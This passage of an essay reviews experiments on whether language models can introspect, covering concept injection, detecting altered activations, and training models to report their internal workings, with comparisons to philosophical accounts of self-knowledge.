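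This is good evidence that a model's report can depend on what governs its choices, but it is not evidence that the model notices a decision. The model is asked how heavily it weighted each feature "while making your decision", but it has made no decision in that conversation. It must be drawing on a lasting preference, as the walker can say that she likes shade without thinking of any particular walk. It is not inferring the preference from its behaviour either, since the conversation contains no examples of that behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that such reports may express stored self-knowledge.

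### Detecting an inserted concept

Lindsey looked for something closer to noticing. He found the pattern of activations for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. Then he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations while it read and answered the question.

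In a hundred trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own odd choice of words.

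In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected what it wrote even though it didn't report the injection. Another time it began to deny noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. It seems to have inferred the thought from its own words. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

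Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, doubt that models recognise the concept even when they succeed. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial recognition would be expected to produce related guesses, such as "ship" for "ocean".

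Models may guess the right concept through a different process from the one that detects the injection. A model with "ocean" added to its activations is likely to write about the ocean eventually, whether or not it has detected anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, Qwen still reported injections about as often. But it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses also came after about 12 words on average, while correct ones took up to 43.

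So these models seem to detect that something is present without detecting what it is. This is the closest machine parallel to FitzRalph's view that a person might be aware of a volition but not of its object. However, an injected concept is not a decision, and some of the positive answers are dubious. At one of the best settings, Qwen also answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to either of those, so a general tendency to agree explains only part of the result.

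Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that after an injection stops, a model retains enough information about the injected concept to distinguish it from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald answer that this information may remain without being available to the mechanism that detects the injection. This seems right, although detection does depend somewhat on content, since Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice". Such a mechanism may still respond more readily to some concepts than to others without identifying which one was injected.

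A report can also depend on the wrong state. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes models that gave numerical ratings of their own emotional states. The ratings changed as expected when researchers altered the relevant activations, so they depended on something internal. But a rating often tracked a different emotional state more closely than the one the model was asked to rate.

### Whether the model meant to write a word

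Another of Lindsey's experiments is more directly about decisions. He gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident and apologised.

Next Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into the activations the model had computed while reading the sentence, before the answer. The model now accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Inserting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, nor did inserting bread after the answer. So the model's judgement depended on its activations from before the word appeared. Unlike the choice blindness experiments, which changed the outcome of a choice, this experiment kept the outcome and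 changed the traces of a choice.

If a decision to write a word is a state that makes the word likely, the inserted concept imitates a decision, and the model's report responds to that concept. But the model may be inferring that it meant the word rather than noticing a decision. Lindsey suggests that it checks whether the word fits what it had been about to write, and a reader of the conversation lacks this internal evidence. Carruthers thinks that people know their own decisions by inference much like this.

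### Unusual states and altered states

Singh and colleagues think that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They accept that an introspective report must involve privileged access, but they also require *second-order* computation, meaning that the model must represent its own state and not merely react to it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold might be right every time without representing anything about itself.

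Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from examples to sort sentences into two groups based on the models' own activations. Success seemed to show that the models could monitor those activations. But the sentences described right and wrong actions, and the groups largely followed that difference. When Singh and colleagues broke the connection between the groups and the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always naming the larger group. In another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models. The models in the original experiment therefore seem to have inferred the groups from the text.

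They had a different complaint about the injected thoughts. On Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" were always true together, so a model could pass by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials on which the text pushed a model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even after instructions to distinguish the two cases. (The researchers could not test Claude, because Anthropic does not give outsiders access to its activations.)

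This result suggests that the models don't recognise injections as such, but it is weaker evidence that they detect nothing about themselves. A man who wakes up feeling strange may not be able to tell whether he has a fever or slept badly, but he has still noticed something about his own condition.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, give a similar answer, and argue that detecting an internal change can be a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. They altered three models' activations at one of ten places in a text, without changing the words, and asked each model which place they had altered. Detecting only that something was odd would not be enough to answer correctly. They looked only at the first token of each answer, so the models could not draw on anything they had just written. On average, the models named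 the right place 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Zou and colleagues also found two groups of components behind these reports. One group affects whether a model reports any change, and the other helps select the place. When they restored the first group to its normal state, the models tended to report no change, even though the second group still carried information about the place. This separates detecting a change from locating it, but it does not show that the model represents the change *as* a change within itself, which is what Singh and colleagues want.

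Locating a change may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested published copies of OLMo 3 from different stages of its training. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Even before training, when the network's settings were random, a simple probe identified the sentence from the activations 37.2 per cent of the time. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In the finished version, the figures were 99.1 and 89.6 per cent.

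The alteration evidently leaves an easily found trace, so a model that reports it may have no wider access to its own workings. The early copies of OLMo also show that a system can contain clear information about its own state and be unable to report it. Augustine held that the mind is certain of its own willing because it is present to itself, but in a language model, at least, presence is not enough for self-report.

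### Training a model to report

If models have little access to their own states, researchers may be able to give them more. The simplest way is to train a model on correct reports. But according to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), the model may learn to rely on another signal that usually accompanies the one it is supposed to report, as someone might guess the temperature from the month without looking at a thermometer. The reports are then accurate for the wrong reason. Altering the intended signal during training reduces this problem, because the substitute no longer gives the right answer.

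Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their ordinary workings, without injecting thoughts into them. Some models contain many small networks called *experts* and use only a few of them for each token. Geiping asked, for example, which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The training compared each answer with what the model had just computed, so that the model would not learn outdated facts about itself.

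The models learned most of the tasks, but they could not learn to report how much of the total weight the leading expert had received. When two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences determined the choice, a trained model could name one of the two but could not tell which it had used. Geiping compares the ability to *proprioception*, people's sense of where their limbs are, and avoids calling it introspection.

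In one of the tasks, Geiping asked models to report a prediction's "decision depth", the earliest layer after which the most probable next token no longer changed. This is a little like asking Libet's participants when they decided, except that the answer is a layer and researchers can check it. But even a perfect answer would show only that training can give models access to their decision depth, not that they have this access without training.

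*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That conclusion seems fair, but it leaves open whether any model is conscious. On Rosenthal's higher-order account, a model that represented its own states in the right way might be conscious, but Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether the detection they found is of the right kind. Lindsey points out that introspection may be irrelevant to consciousness on theories that require a biological brain.

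None of these experiments tests whether a model can report a choice it has made but not yet written down. Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could wait until a probe like Esakkiraja's indicated a choice, ask the model whether it had decided and what, and compare its answer with the probe's reading. They could then change the model's internal state and ask again. If the report changed with the choice before the model had written anything that revealed it, the model could not have inferred the choice from its own text.
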